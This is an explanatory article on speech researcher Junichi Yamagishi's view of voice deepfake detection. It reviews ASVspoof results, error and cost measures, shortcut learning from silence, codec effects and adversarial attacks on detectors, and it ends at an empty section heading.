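# Junichi Yamagishi on the limits of deepfake detection and the arms race with voice cloning

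## What Yamagishi argues and how voice deepfake detectors work

Junichi Yamagishi is a speech researcher and professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII). He built voice-cloning systems before helping to found ASVspoof, the main series of public tests for detectors of synthetic speech. He argues that no fixed detector is enough, because a detector works on the kinds of fake in its training data and new speech generators keep arriving. In a 2025 talk, *音声生成AI・ボイスクローンの悪用対策* ("Countering the misuse of speech-generating AI and voice clones"), he says that however robust a team makes its detector, it will eventually have to rebuild the dataset and retrain the model.

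Other researchers describe the contest between voice cloning and detection as an arms race. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, write that it has become more intense and complex. That description fits, though Yamagishi's has been milder. In *Automatic detection of generated voices and faces* (2021), he spoke of an "equilibrium between spoofing and anti-spoofing technologies" that seemed to be holding, because a detector that learns from data can improve as synthesis improves. In 2019, after he told a reporter that the best system in that year's ASVspoof round erred only 0.22% of the time, Axios' *Defending against audio deepfakes before it's too late* similarly concluded that audio defenders might keep up with the forgers. But in the 2021 talk Yamagishi also reported that detectors trained on ASVspoof data lost much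 of their accuracy on other databases. So any equilibrium lasts only while somebody keeps supplying the detector with recent fakes.

### From cloning voices to detecting them

Yamagishi worked on voice cloning before he turned to detection. According to his profile on researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers, he received his doctorate in 2006 for a pioneering thesis on speaker-adaptive synthesis, which fits a synthetic voice to a particular person. He then moved to the University of Edinburgh, where he worked on automating cloning and cloned a thousand people's voices. He produced the VCTK (Voice Cloning Toolkit) dataset there between 2011 and 2013, and by his own account he realised during those years that clones could be used for attacks. In 2013 he co-organised a conference session on spoofing, the usual word for deepfake speech aimed at a system that checks voices. He dates the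 start of ASVspoof to that year, and its first public dataset followed in 2015.

In NII Today's *フェイクに挑む* (2019) ("Taking on fakes"), an interview in the institute's magazine, Yamagishi said his group's stance was to keep advancing voice synthesis while preparing defences against its misuse. He pointed out that synthesis can give people who have lost their voice to illness their old voice back. He also had a practical reason to continue, because the quality of the test data for detectors depends on the quality of the synthesis used to make it. From 2018 to 2023 he led VoicePersonae, a project that pursued both aims. *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025), published by JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work, describes how the researchers split into an offensive and a defensive side and competed.

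Better synthesis also helps attackers. In 2023, Yamagishi said in NII Today's *The Challenge to Generative AI* that anybody could now get a computer to imitate somebody's voice accurately. He added that the underlying technology had existed since about 2018, but that processing time and cost had delayed its spread. Google and Microsoft already had synthetic voices that listeners could not tell from human ones, so withholding one laboratory's releases would probably have changed little, although that does not show that those releases were harmless.

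### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector, also called a "countermeasure" in the technical literature, scores how likely a recording is to be bona fide, meaning that it comes from a real person. The recording is a waveform, typically 16,000 measurements for each second of sound. The detector's first stage, the front end, turns these measurements into features. In older designs, the features describe how much energy the sound has in each frequency band from one moment to the next. In newer ones, they are the internal values of a large network already trained on a great deal of natural speech. The second stage, the back end, condenses the features into a single score. Developers train the system on labelled examples of bona fide and spoofed speech until the two kinds receive different scores. The operator then picks a threshold, and the system passes recordings that score above it and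 flags the rest.

The scores of real and fake speech overlap, so wherever the threshold is set, the detector rejects some real people and accepts some fakes. Raising the threshold lets fewer fakes through but rejects more real people. Researchers report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are the same. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

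A detector with a low EER can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls, 10 of them fake, and runs a detector with a 5% error rate both ways. The detector flags about 500 of the 9,990 genuine callers and catches 9 or 10 of the fakes, so about 98% of its alarms are false. The call centre could lower the threshold to raise fewer alarms, but it would miss more fakes. The EER is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator also needs to know how rare fakes are and how serious each kind of mistake is. The ASVspoof organisers therefore also compute a detection cost that weights the errors by both factors.

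In his 2025 Japanese talk, Yamagishi described experiments on which part of a detector matters most. When his group kept the features fixed and changed the network design, the EER on ASVspoof 2019 data stayed between 2.9% and 3.2%. Changing the training objective kept it between 2.6% and 3.4%. Changing the features made a much larger difference. Two kinds gave about 3%, a third gave 8.5%, and combining all three lowered the EER to 1.1%. Adding a fourth model, which learns its own features from the raw waveform, lowered it to 0.87%. Yamagishi explains that different generators leave different traces, and no single way of describing sound brings out all of them. He says the design of the classifier matters rather little once the features are right.

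### Artefacts and signs of a live speaker

In his 2025 keynote, *Detecting the Undetectable*, Yamagishi divides the field by two broad ideas about what a detector should look for. Speech researchers mostly look for artefacts, the differences, audible or not, that remain in generated speech because a generator only approximates a real waveform. Security researchers have tended to look for liveness, meaning physical signs that a person is speaking into the microphone.

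In 2015, Yamagishi and several colleagues proposed a liveness test that treats pop noise, the small burst made when breath hits a microphone directly, as evidence of a living speaker. Another method, by Linghan Zhang and colleagues, compares when each sound reaches several microphones in one phone. This lets the software tell a person from a loudspeaker, because the source of the sound shifts inside a human mouth from one speech sound to the next, while a loudspeaker stays in place.

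Checks for breath or a moving mouth do not depend on which generator the attacker used, so a new voice-cloning tool does not make them out of date. But the defender needs some control over the recording. Detecting pop noise requires a microphone close to the mouth and no pop filter, and detecting mouth movement requires the right phone. A clip from a video site gives the defender no such control. Yamagishi's talks deal mainly with artefact detectors, which work on any recording but depend on whatever traces generators leave behind.

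### What speaker verification adds

In banking and similar uses, the detector protects a speaker verification system, which decides whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. A neural network trained to tell thousands of speakers apart converts each recording into a list of numbers called a speaker vector. The system compares the caller's vector with the one it stored when the customer enrolled, and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough.

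A good clone defeats this comparison because similarity is exactly what its maker aimed for. Yamagishi gives an extreme case from the ASVspoof 2019 data, a generator that joins up fragments of recorded speech. A verification system that was state of the art at the time rated its output as closer to the target speakers than their own genuine recordings, with an EER of about 65%. (In this use a high EER is good news for the attacker.)

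Yamagishi's standard layout therefore puts the detector first and speaker verification behind it. The detector has to stop clones because they may well pass verification, while verification has to catch human impostors, whose real voices pass the detector. A genuine customer must pass both, and either can reject her by mistake, so the two should be judged by their joint errors. When the target is a person, on social media or an ordinary phone call, there is usually no enrolled voice to compare with, and the detector works alone.

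### A class that changes after training

Detectors sort speech into two classes, bona fide and spoofed. Yamagishi says this is not an ordinary two-class problem, because the spoofed class changes after training. Someone who trains a classifier to find fractures in X-rays can expect next year's fractures to look much like this year's, but spoofed speech is whatever the current generators produce. New generators appear after the detector is finished, and nobody can know all of them beforehand. Each may leave artefacts that were absent from the training data. Researchers call a spoofing method that was not in the training data an unseen attack.

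The bona fide class is steadier, and Yamagishi builds on this asymmetry: collecting every generator's output in advance is impossible, but collecting a large amount of natural speech is not. (It is not perfectly steady. Phone lines and compression alter real voices too.)

In theory, defenders also benefit from keeping their detectors private. In a generative adversarial network, a common way to train generators, the generator improves by training against a detector whose internal values are all available to it. An attacker with the same access to a bank's detector could keep adjusting fakes until they passed. In his 2021 talk, Yamagishi assumed that attackers lack this access because the service provider keeps its model private. The 2025 Japanese talk adds that the defender can run several detectors at once and update them when necessary. How far this advantage holds depends on what the provider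 deploys. Yamagishi's own group publishes detection models for anyone to download, and a company that used one unchanged would give attackers access to its detector's internal values.

Defenders also cannot tell by inspecting a detector whether it will work on speech from a new generator. In 2021, Yamagishi described neural detectors as highly accurate but opaque, and wanted them to provide evidence for their verdicts, for instance by marking the synthetic part of a recording. Without a reliable account of which artefacts a detector depends on, defenders have to test it on a new method's output to learn whether it can detect that method.

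### The zero-day attack period

The keynote presents this as a timeline. A team trains its first model on data containing attacks A and B. Then attacks C and D appear, and for a while the team is still running a model trained on neither. The team collects examples of the new attacks, adds them to the first dataset, trains a second model on the combined data and puts it into service. Later attacks E and F appear, and the cycle starts again. The older fakes stay in the training data because the updated detector must still recognise them.

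Yamagishi uses the term "zero-day attack period" for the time between when a new deepfake method appears and when the detection model is updated to cover it. The term comes from software security, where a zero-day flaw is one that attackers can exploit before a fix exists. He says that updating the detector more often shortens this period but raises costs.

His diagram has no numbers, but a made-up example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose new generators appear at random times, a team closes its data collection every six months, and preparing the data, retraining and testing take another month. The detector then lacks training on a new generator for an average of four months, three until the next collection closes and one until the updated model is ready. Monthly updates would reduce that average to about six weeks, but the team would have to do six times as many. Even more frequent updates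 could not reduce it below one month, because each update takes that long. To get below a month, the team would have to make each update faster or have a detector that already works reasonably well on methods it was not trained on.

That second route has some promise. Yamagishi notes in the keynote that new deepfake methods appear almost daily but that many share artefacts with older ones, so a sufficiently rich dataset need not include them all. JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) likewise reports unnamed researchers at NII arguing that models trained on real human data and the output of thousands of generators can start to catch fakes they were never shown. Such a detector would make many zero-day periods less dangerous, but not those of generators whose artefacts really are new. For these, the zero-day period starts when the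 tool appears, which may be well before any defender has heard of it. Yamagishi lists quickly identifying the tools the public is actually using among the problems he has not solved.

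## ASVspoof 2019 and 2021: new generators, telephone lines and compressed audio

The organisers of ASVspoof 2019 included unseen attacks in the test. They gave the competing teams fakes from six generators to train on, then judged the detectors on fakes from 13. Yamagishi explained in his 2021 talk that two of the 13 also appeared in the training data, four were variants of methods there, and seven were new. The dataset therefore lists 19 methods, of which 17 are distinct. Some were text-to-speech systems, which read written text aloud in the target's voice. Others used voice conversion, which turns a recording of one person into the voice of another, and a few combined the two. The collection contains more than 100,000 utterances from over 100 English speakers, according to Wang and Yamagishi's NII poster, *フェイク音声の検出 (Anti-spoofing)*.

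Of the 154 companies and research groups that entered, 49 submitted results, according to NII Today. Yamagishi told the magazine that the results exceeded his expectations. An American security company built the system with the 0.22% error by combining several detection models. Xin Wang, his NII colleague and fellow organiser, warned in the same interview that a single model would be much less accurate. The best teams detected a text-to-speech system whose flaws listeners could not hear, but a voice-conversion method labelled A17 remained difficult to detect.

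The test varied the generator and little else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *ASVspoof 2021* that the audio in the early rounds was largely free of noise and compression. All the real speech in the 2019 task came from VCTK, the dataset Yamagishi had produced in Edinburgh. A team could reach 0.2% without its detector being tested on phone audio, mp3 files or speech recorded in another studio.

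### Telephone lines

The 2021 organisers supplied no new training data, so teams had to train on the clean 2019 recordings, although they could add noise or run the recordings through compression software. For the telephone task, the organisers used the same 13 generators as in the 2019 evaluation but sent the real and fake speech over phone connections. Most conditions used internet calls, some within a local network and some from France to Italy or Singapore. In one condition, calls went from a mobile phone in Spain through the public telephone network. The calls used six codecs (methods of compressing audio), and a seventh condition left the speech untransmitted for comparison. Every condition had the same balance of speakers and generators, so any difference in error between conditions came from the transmission.

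Detection still mostly worked on speech sent over phone lines. The best system had an EER of 1.32%, against 9.26% for the best of the organisers' baseline detectors. In his 2025 Japanese talk, Yamagishi said the median EER of the ten best systems ranged from 1.87% to 5.59% depending on the condition. The distance a call travelled made almost no difference, but Liu and colleagues found that detectors did better on higher-bandwidth lines, which kept frequencies above 4 kHz. A traditional phone line cannot represent those frequencies because it carries only 8,000 measurements per second. The worst conditions were the public telephone network and GSM, an old mobile codec with a very low bitrate.

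All five leading teams had prepared by distorting their training data in some way. In *Investigating self-supervised front ends for speech spoofing countermeasures*, Wang and Yamagishi (2021) trained a detector on the clean recordings alone. It used LFCC, one of the older frequency-band features, and its EER was 2.8% on untransmitted speech, about 14% on most of the narrow-band internet calls, and 50%, no better than guessing, on calls that used Opus, a modern internet codec.

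Compression can hurt a detector in two ways. A codec saves space by discarding detail that listeners hardly notice, and a generator's artefacts may lie in that detail. Compression also adds distortions to real and fake speech alike, which can mask the remaining artefacts. Wang and Yamagishi looked for the vulnerable detail by filtering out one frequency band at a time. When they removed the band from 5.6 to 7.2 kHz, the LFCC detector's error on a sample of 2019 clips rose from 4% to 46%. A detector that relies so heavily on one high band is vulnerable to any codec that alters it. But lost bandwidth cannot fully explain the errors, because the same detector did far better on phone calls with nothing above 4 kHz than on Opus calls that kept the higher frequencies.

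### Compressed audio from new sources

The 2021 round also had a deepfake task, simulating speech posted online. The organisers encoded clips as mp3, m4a or ogg, at lower and higher bitrates, then decoded them. Some clips went through two codecs, as happens when somebody takes a fake from one site and uploads it to another. The organisers also added entries from the 2018 and 2020 Voice Conversion Challenges, public contests in imitating voices, which brought the number of generation methods to more than 100. They included the real recordings from those contests as well, with 26 speakers from two corpora that no earlier ASVspoof round had used.

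During the competition, teams could check their progress on a practice set drawn from the 2019 sources. On that set, 23 of the 33 systems had an EER below 10%, and the best was under 1%. On the final set, the lowest EER was 15.63%.

In *ASVspoof 2021*, the organisers' first summary, written for the challenge workshop, Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) called the round's results "extremely encouraging" and described those for the telephone and deepfake tasks as close to earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues, who included Yamagishi and the other organisers, later concluded in a longer analysis that detectors resisted compression fairly well but generalised poorly to speech from new sources. This later conclusion fits the results better. Even double compression did only modest damage among the ten best systems, with errors slightly above those for ogg alone and below those for mp3 or m4a.

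In his 2025 talk, Yamagishi attributed the failure to the added generators. He said the features and network designs had probably become too specialised in detecting the methods in the 2019 dataset, and that detectors needed features that generalise better.

The breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports the charge of over-specialisation but points to a different cause, unfamiliar real speech. They recalculated the best system's error for different combinations of real and fake speech sources. With real speech from the 2019 source, the error was 0.33% against the 2019 fakes and 0.60% against the fakes from the two Voice Conversion Challenges. With real speech from the 2018 challenge, the error against all the fakes rose to 23.39%, and with real speech from the 2020 challenge it was 16.98%. The detector gave unfamiliar real people low scores, much like those it gave to fakes. Moving the threshold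 would not have fixed this, because the EER already uses a threshold chosen for each combination.

This complicates Yamagishi's picture of bona fide speech as the steadier class. Real speech may change little from year to year, but a detector that has learned it from one corpus can still misjudge real speech from another. (The generator mattered as well. Within the Voice Conversion Challenge material, fakes whose final waveform came from a neural network were harder to detect than those made with older techniques.)

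### Silence as a shortcut

One objection is that part of this failure is due to the benchmark. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Müller and colleagues among reports that detectors may rely on the silent parts of a recording. In the 2019 data, the real recordings have long silences at the start or end. Voice conversion tends to preserve these because it works from an existing recording, but the text-to-speech systems produced clips without them. A detector could therefore score well by measuring silence, without learning how synthetic speech sounds.

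The organisers had prepared a check. They mixed into the 2021 evaluation a hidden set of clips from which they had removed the silence, and did not tell the teams. On the telephone and deepfake tasks, the top systems' errors rose from under 10% on comparable clips with silence to more than 20% without it. The organisers then ran their own baseline detectors on clips with only some of the silence removed. For one of them, on the telephone task, the results were:

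| Silence removed | EER |
|---|---|
| None | 9.50% |
| Between words only | 7.80% |
| At both ends only | 35.00% |
| All | 37.97% |

Cutting the silence at the ends of the audio made the detector perform worse. The editing itself doesn't explain the drop, because cutting the pauses between words did no harm.

Liu and colleagues also tried a detector that measured only the share of a clip that was silent. On uncompressed clips, it separated the 2019 real speech from the Voice Conversion Challenge fakes with an error of 9.19%. This weakens the comparison in the previous section, because the best system's 0.60% error on the same pairing may partly reflect differences in silence. The new fakes may therefore be harder to detect than that figure suggests. When the real speech came from the 2018 or 2020 challenge instead, the silence measure did little better than chance. The organisers think the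 submitted detectors had probably learned to recognise real speech partly by its silences, and so failed on new real recordings with different silences.

The objection therefore counts against the good results as well as the bad ones. It is unclear how much of the 0.2% error from 2019 depended on silence. Silence alone cannot account for it, because the silence measure had an error of about 25% on the 2019 material. But a bank could not rely on silence anyway, since an attacker can trim or pad a clip in seconds.

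Liu and colleagues concluded that detectors should not use the length of silences as a cue, but might use what the silences contain, because the background sound of a real room can be legitimate evidence. They called for later rounds to include more varied real speech, newer generators and material from actual social media. The problem of detectors relying on shortcuts persists. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) models how a recording is produced and uses controlled interventions to find out which shortcuts a detector has learned.

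### Features learned from natural speech

Self-supervised speech models, large networks that learn from recordings without labels, provided a partial remedy. One of them, wav2vec 2.0, learns by picking the right content for hidden parts of a recording from several candidates, which requires no fakes. Wang and Yamagishi replaced the LFCC features with the internal values of a wav2vec 2.0 model already trained on speech in many languages. They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training together with the rest of the detector, using only the 2019 training set. The table compares the two kinds of feature with the same back end, over three training runs each.

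| Test set | LFCC features, EER | Fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 2.98–3.33% | 2.31–3.08% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 20.38–27.06% | 7.18–7.62% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 23.05–27.22% | 5.44–6.68% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 27.98–31.21% | 0.24–0.41% |

They perform similarly on the 2019 test, so anybody who had looked only at that test would have missed the improvement. The last row shows that the LFCC detector did worse on the 2015 fakes than on anything else, which is surprising because older fakes ought to be easy to detect. But a detector can do as badly on old fakes as on new ones if they do not resemble its training data.

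The 31.21% in that row also appears in Yamagishi's 2025 slides, again for the LFCC detector, but his chart seems to place it with mp3-compressed speech from the 2020 Voice Conversion Challenge. In the paper's main results, it is the error on the ASVspoof 2015 test in the third training run.

*Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (2022), by Hemlata Tak and colleagues including Yamagishi, went further by adding artificial distortions to the training recordings. Liu and colleagues list its error rates as 0.82% on the telephone task and 2.85% on the deepfake task, both lower than those of the best competition entries. The comparison is not quite fair because the competition rules barred models trained on outside speech.

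Yamagishi says the reason the new features helped so much is unknown, but he offers a possible explanation, which he poses as a question. Defenders can collect natural speech in bulk, though not every fake, and features learned from so much natural speech may distinguish it more clearly from fakes. His guess fits the finding that unfamiliar real speech caused much of the 2021 failure. It also fits a comparison by Wang and Yamagishi of two wav2vec models of the same size, without fine-tuning. The model trained only on audiobooks had an error of about 19–21% on the deepfake task, while the one also trained on phone conversations and volunteers' recordings had an error of 7–9%.

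Their paper offers another explanation, compatible with his. The new detectors relied mainly on frequencies between 0.1 and 2.4 kHz, which carry much of the information about speech sounds, and made little use of the high band that the LFCC detector needed. Pre-training on varied recordings may have taught the network to focus on the speech and ignore the channel. This does not settle the silence question, because Wang and Yamagishi left the silences in their test clips.

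The gain was also uneven across generators. On the 2019 test, fine-tuned wav2vec features cut the average error on the troublesome A17 from 14.49% to 0.12%. But with the same back end, the error rose from 0.17% to 12.86% on A11, a text-to-speech method that the LFCC detector had caught almost every time.

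## ASVspoof 5: adversarial attacks, neural codecs and joint tests with speaker verification

For ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, the organisers replaced the studio recordings of about 100 speakers that earlier rounds had mostly used. The new real speech covers nearly 2,000 speakers and comes from LibriVox, a collection of free audiobooks that volunteers read at home or in the office on their own equipment. The organisers also dealt with the silence problem by trimming the silence at both ends of the test clips. They evened out the peak volume of these clips and cut extracts of random length, so that a detector could no longer gain from measuring silence, volume or length. They left the training clips unchanged, so a detector could still learn such shortcuts, but they would not help it in the test.

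Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, report the results of 53 teams. Yamagishi is the last of the paper's 11 authors, and its conclusions are the organisers' joint ones. The training data contained fakes from eight text-to-speech systems, and the evaluation used 16 other attacks. Nine of these were ordinary text-to-speech or voice conversion. The other seven were adversarial attacks, meaning spoofed speech that somebody has altered further so that a detector or a verification system misjudges it. In the closed condition, teams could train their detectors only on the supplied data. The open condition also allowed outside data and pre-trained models such as wav2vec 2.0, as long as these did not overlap with the test. (Attack labels start afresh in each round, so A17 below is not the A17 of 2019.)

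The contributors who supplied the fakes could also test them on stand-in detectors and a stand-in verification system, then adjust their generators over several rounds, as Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025) describe in an earlier paper of the same name, *ASVspoof 5*. Three of the five contributors raised the stand-ins' error rates. The other two made little use of the option, probably because of the effort, but Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that a real attacker would never use it.

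### A cost instead of an error rate

The EER treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, so the organisers replaced it as the main measure with a detection cost:

detection cost = 1.90 × share of real speech rejected + share of fakes accepted

The weight of 1.90 assumes that accepting a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a real recording, and that 5% of recordings are fake. Real recordings are then 19 times as common as fakes, and dividing 19 by 10 gives 1.9. A system that accepts everything has a cost of 1, so a useful detector has to score lower. The minimum detection cost is the lowest cost a detector can reach at any threshold. A detector that makes both mistakes 10% of the time has a cost of 0.29.

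Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in a first overview, under the same title, that the best closed-condition entry had a minimum detection cost of 0.24 and an EER of 8.61%, and the best open-condition entry had 0.075 and 2.59%. Two baseline detectors that had been competitive in earlier rounds had EERs of 29% and 36%.

These minimum costs assume that the operator has found the ideal threshold, which requires knowing which test clips are fake. A real operator has to set the threshold beforehand. If a detector's scores are well calibrated, meaning that they correctly express how strongly the evidence favours real speech, the operator can calculate the threshold from the assumed costs and frequencies. Here it was about −0.64. The top open-condition system scored every clip between 0 and 1, so at that threshold it would have accepted every fake, for an actual cost of 1. Wang and colleagues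 showed that a one-line formula, which converts probabilities into the expected kind of score, largely fixed this. The third-ranked system's scores were calibrated from the start, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138 when the threshold was set in advance. Poor calibration is much easier to fix than an inability to tell real from fake, but ranking systems by minimum cost doesn't show which ones are poorly calibrated.

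### An old generator and a downloadable one

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was A19, which uses MaryTTS, an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech. The easiest were A21 and A29, two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample. In the open condition, A19 was among the easiest to detect.

The training data may explain this, although the organisers did not test the explanation. All eight training generators used the same type of neural vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform. A detector that has learned to recognise the traces of that vocoder will find none in A19, whose waveform is real speech apart from the joins. The pre-trained models used in the open condition had learned from far more natural speech, which may have helped detectors notice that the fragments did not belong together. For Yamagishi's argument, this means that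 a zero-day period can result from an old method that defenders left out of their training data, not just from a new tool.

The hardest attack to detect in the open condition was A28, with a detection cost of 0.33, which corresponds to an EER of at least 11%. A28 is a ready-made version of YourTTS, a voice-cloning system that anyone could download with the Coqui speech toolkit. The results paper does not explain why it was so hard to detect. The explanation suggested for A19 does not apply, because A28 uses the same type of vocoder as attacks in the training data.

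### Neural codecs and the definition of a fake

The organisers also compressed part of the test speech, real and fake, with older codecs and with Encodec, a neural codec. Encodec was the hardest condition, whether applied alone or after mp3. In the closed condition, the best system had a cost of 0.35 on Encodec speech and the second-best 0.55. In the open condition, the median cost among the better half of entries was 0.26 on Encodec speech, compared with less than 0.2 for the older codecs. Pre-trained models helped a great deal but did not remove the difficulty.

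Older codecs mostly discard detail, whereas a neural codec such as Encodec reduces speech to a compact code and uses a neural network to rebuild the waveform, much as a speech generator's vocoder does. Real speech that has passed through Encodec can therefore carry artefacts that resemble those of fake speech.

Some participants asked the organisers what counts as spoofed speech. ASVspoof 5 defines a recording as spoofed if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it, and real speech remains bona fide after neural compression. Wang and colleagues concede that the distinction is narrowing, that vocoder traces alone may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake, and that the definition will have to evolve. Neural speech enhancement, which cleans up noisy recordings, may cause the same confusion.

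Neural codecs pose a more basic problem for artefact detection than a new generator does. Defenders can collect examples from a new generator and label them as fake. But if phones and messaging apps adopt neural codecs, a detector that treats any waveform produced by a neural network as fake will reject genuine callers. It will have to be retrained to distinguish synthetic speech from genuine speech that has passed through a codec, and the difference may be small.

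### Adversarial attacks

The seven adversarial attacks used two published methods. Malafide targets the detector, and Malacopula targets speaker verification. Three attacks used Malafide, three used Malacopula, and one combined them.

In the closed condition, Malafide substantially raised the detectors' median cost on speech from A17, a text-to-speech system. Malacopula harmed stand-alone detectors less, as expected given its target, and the top-ranked detector did better on speech altered with it. In the open condition, adversarial attacks were still generally harder to detect than ordinary ones, but by a much smaller margin.

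These results bear on the assumption, which Yamagishi repeats in his July 2025 talk, that attackers cannot see inside a defender's detectors. The ASVspoof 5 attackers could not see inside the teams' systems either, because teams submitted scores rather than models, and most of the leading entries combined several detectors. Malafide still made detection considerably worse in the closed condition. Hiding detectors and combining several of them makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Malafide may have worked because the leading systems are built alike, a trend that Wang and colleagues criticise on other grounds, and an attack that works on one detector may carry over to others of similar design.

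Yamagishi has not said much about adversarial attacks on detectors in his recent talks, and the slides of his 2025 keynote list them among the important topics he could not cover. He helped organise the ASVspoof round that introduced them, so he clearly takes them seriously. But his case for regular retraining is about generators that leave new artefacts, and it is still unclear how well retraining would work against an attacker who adjusts fakes to each new version of the detector.

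### Why the two parts need a joint test

A fake gets into a bank account only if the detector classifies it as real speech and speaker verification accepts it as the customer. Either system's error rate alone is a poor guide to how often both happen. The clearest example is the 2019 attack A16, also made with MaryTTS, which verification scored higher than the target speakers' own recordings. Verification gave no protection, so every A16 clip that the detector missed was likely to succeed. By contrast, a detector could miss many fakes that sound nothing like the customer without much harm, because verification would stop them.

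The organisers first built this into the scoring with the tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF. According to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the overview of that round, the t-DCF was meant to reflect how spoofing and detectors together affect how reliable verification is. It covers four errors: the detector rejects a real customer, verification rejects a real customer, the system accepts a human impostor, or the system accepts a spoof. The t-DCF multiplies each error rate by the assumed cost of the error and the assumed frequency of that kind of caller, then adds up the results.

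The t-DCF requires two separate parts, one after the other. In the challenges, the organisers supplied the verification scores themselves, so that teams competed only on their detectors. That makes for a fair comparison of detectors but cannot assess a team's own verification system, or a single network that does both jobs. For ASVspoof 5 they adopted the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), which needs only the final score for each caller, however the system arrives at it:

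a-DCF = 1.58 × missed targets + 0.16 × accepted impostors + 0.84 × accepted spoofs

Missed targets are genuine customers whom the system rejects, and each term is the share of one kind of caller that the system misjudges. The weights are based on the assumptions that about 94% of callers are genuine, 1% are human impostors and 5% are spoofs, and that wrongly accepting somebody is ten times as serious as wrongly rejecting a customer.

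A hypothetical bank's system that rejects 5% of customers, accepts 2% of human impostors and accepts 30% of spoofs has a cost of 0.079 + 0.003 + 0.252, or about 0.33. If a better detector cuts the share of spoofs accepted to 5% and nothing else changes, the cost falls to 0.12. If the bank instead reaches the same 5% by being stricter, and so rejects 20% of its customers, the cost rises to 0.36. Accepting everyone gives a cost of 1.

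Stopping every human impostor would save this bank only 0.003. This helps explain why the leading teams put most of their effort into detection, typically combining 3 to 12 detectors with one or two verification models. The saving is small partly because spoofs are assumed to be about five times as common as human impostors. A bank that gets few deepfake calls would need different weights, and might then prefer another system.

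The best a-DCF was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one (0.0756 in the 2024 overview). The organisers' verification system scored 0.69 with no detector, and adding one of their baseline detectors lowered this only to 0.68. A single network that handled both tasks did better, at 0.57, but the top teams all used separate detectors and verification models and combined their scores. *ASVspoof 5* therefore does not settle which design is better. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) tests an intermediate design on the same data, with two detectors optimised together.

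Malacopula did much more damage in the joint test. In the closed condition, it raised the median a-DCF among the better half of the entries by more than 0.1. If the other errors stayed the same, that would mean accepting about 12 more spoofs in every hundred. Testing the detectors alone might have made Malacopula look like a minor threat, because it mainly affects speaker verification.

### The same detectors on other data

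All these scores come from a single dataset. The organisers invited the five best teams from the open condition to run their systems on other data, and four accepted, though the top-ranked team was not among them. Each test set had 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips. One set came from In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech by 58 celebrities and politicians taken from social networks and video sites. The table gives the EERs, with teams listed by their challenge codes.

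| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.37% | 3.30% | 4.23% | 4.33% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.80% | 10.40% | 12.30% | 10.60% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.27% | 17.33% | 16.73% | 26.63% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.73% | 18.70% | 13.13% | 25.57% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.57% | 10.63% | 14.87% | 14.20% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.71% | 13.37% | 10.20% | 6.85% |

Every error rate outside ASVspoof 5 is above 10%, except T43's on In-the-Wild. But T43 did worst on the 2019 and telephone data, so a system's good result on one outside dataset is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Systems that did well on the 2024 fakes did badly on the 2019 ones, which earlier detectors had identified easily. The best entry in the 2019 challenge had an error rate of 0.22%.

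Training a detector on more data does not always make it more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained a wav2vec-based detector on seven combinations of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets and tested it on 14 datasets. The best combination overall was 2015 with ASVspoof 5, which had an error of 12.65% over all the test data combined. Its error was 2.01% on In-the-Wild but 25.88% on Codecfake, a set of fakes made with neural codecs. Adding the 2019 training data more than halved the error on the 2019 test, from 8.83% to 3.89%, but raised the overall error to 14.09%. No combination brought the error on Codecfake below 21%, and the organisers judged that none was acceptable across all the datasets.

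This supports Yamagishi's view that a detector is limited by what it was trained on. It also complicates his remedy of updating the detector with more data, which improved detection in some cases and made it worse in others. Teams therefore have to retest an updated detector on old material as well as new.

### Audiobooks as a source of real speech

Researchers have repeatedly criticised ASVspoof for taking its real speech from a single source. Wang and colleagues largely accept the criticism. LibriVox recordings come from many rooms and microphones, but the speakers are all reading books aloud, which is not how people talk on the phone or in video clips. The organisers still defend using uniform real speech for training, because a detector is then more likely to learn the traces left by generators than incidental differences between recordings. They agree that real and fake speech for testing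 should come from several settings.

Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, measured how much the choice of real speech matters. They paired the output of 164 generators with nine kinds of real speech and calculated an EER for each pairing. For one wav2vec-based detector trained on the 2019 data, the average EER against the same fakes was 1% when the real speech came from VCTK, the source of that training data. It was 5% with clean audiobook recordings, 11% with recorded meetings, and 20% and 22% with two sets of celebrity interviews, in which people may speak fast in noisy public places. The VCTK figure is low partly because the detector was trained on speech from that source, but a test with only audiobooks as real speech would still have missed most of the detector's difficulty with interviews.

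## Fakes from social media, detector updates and defences beyond detection

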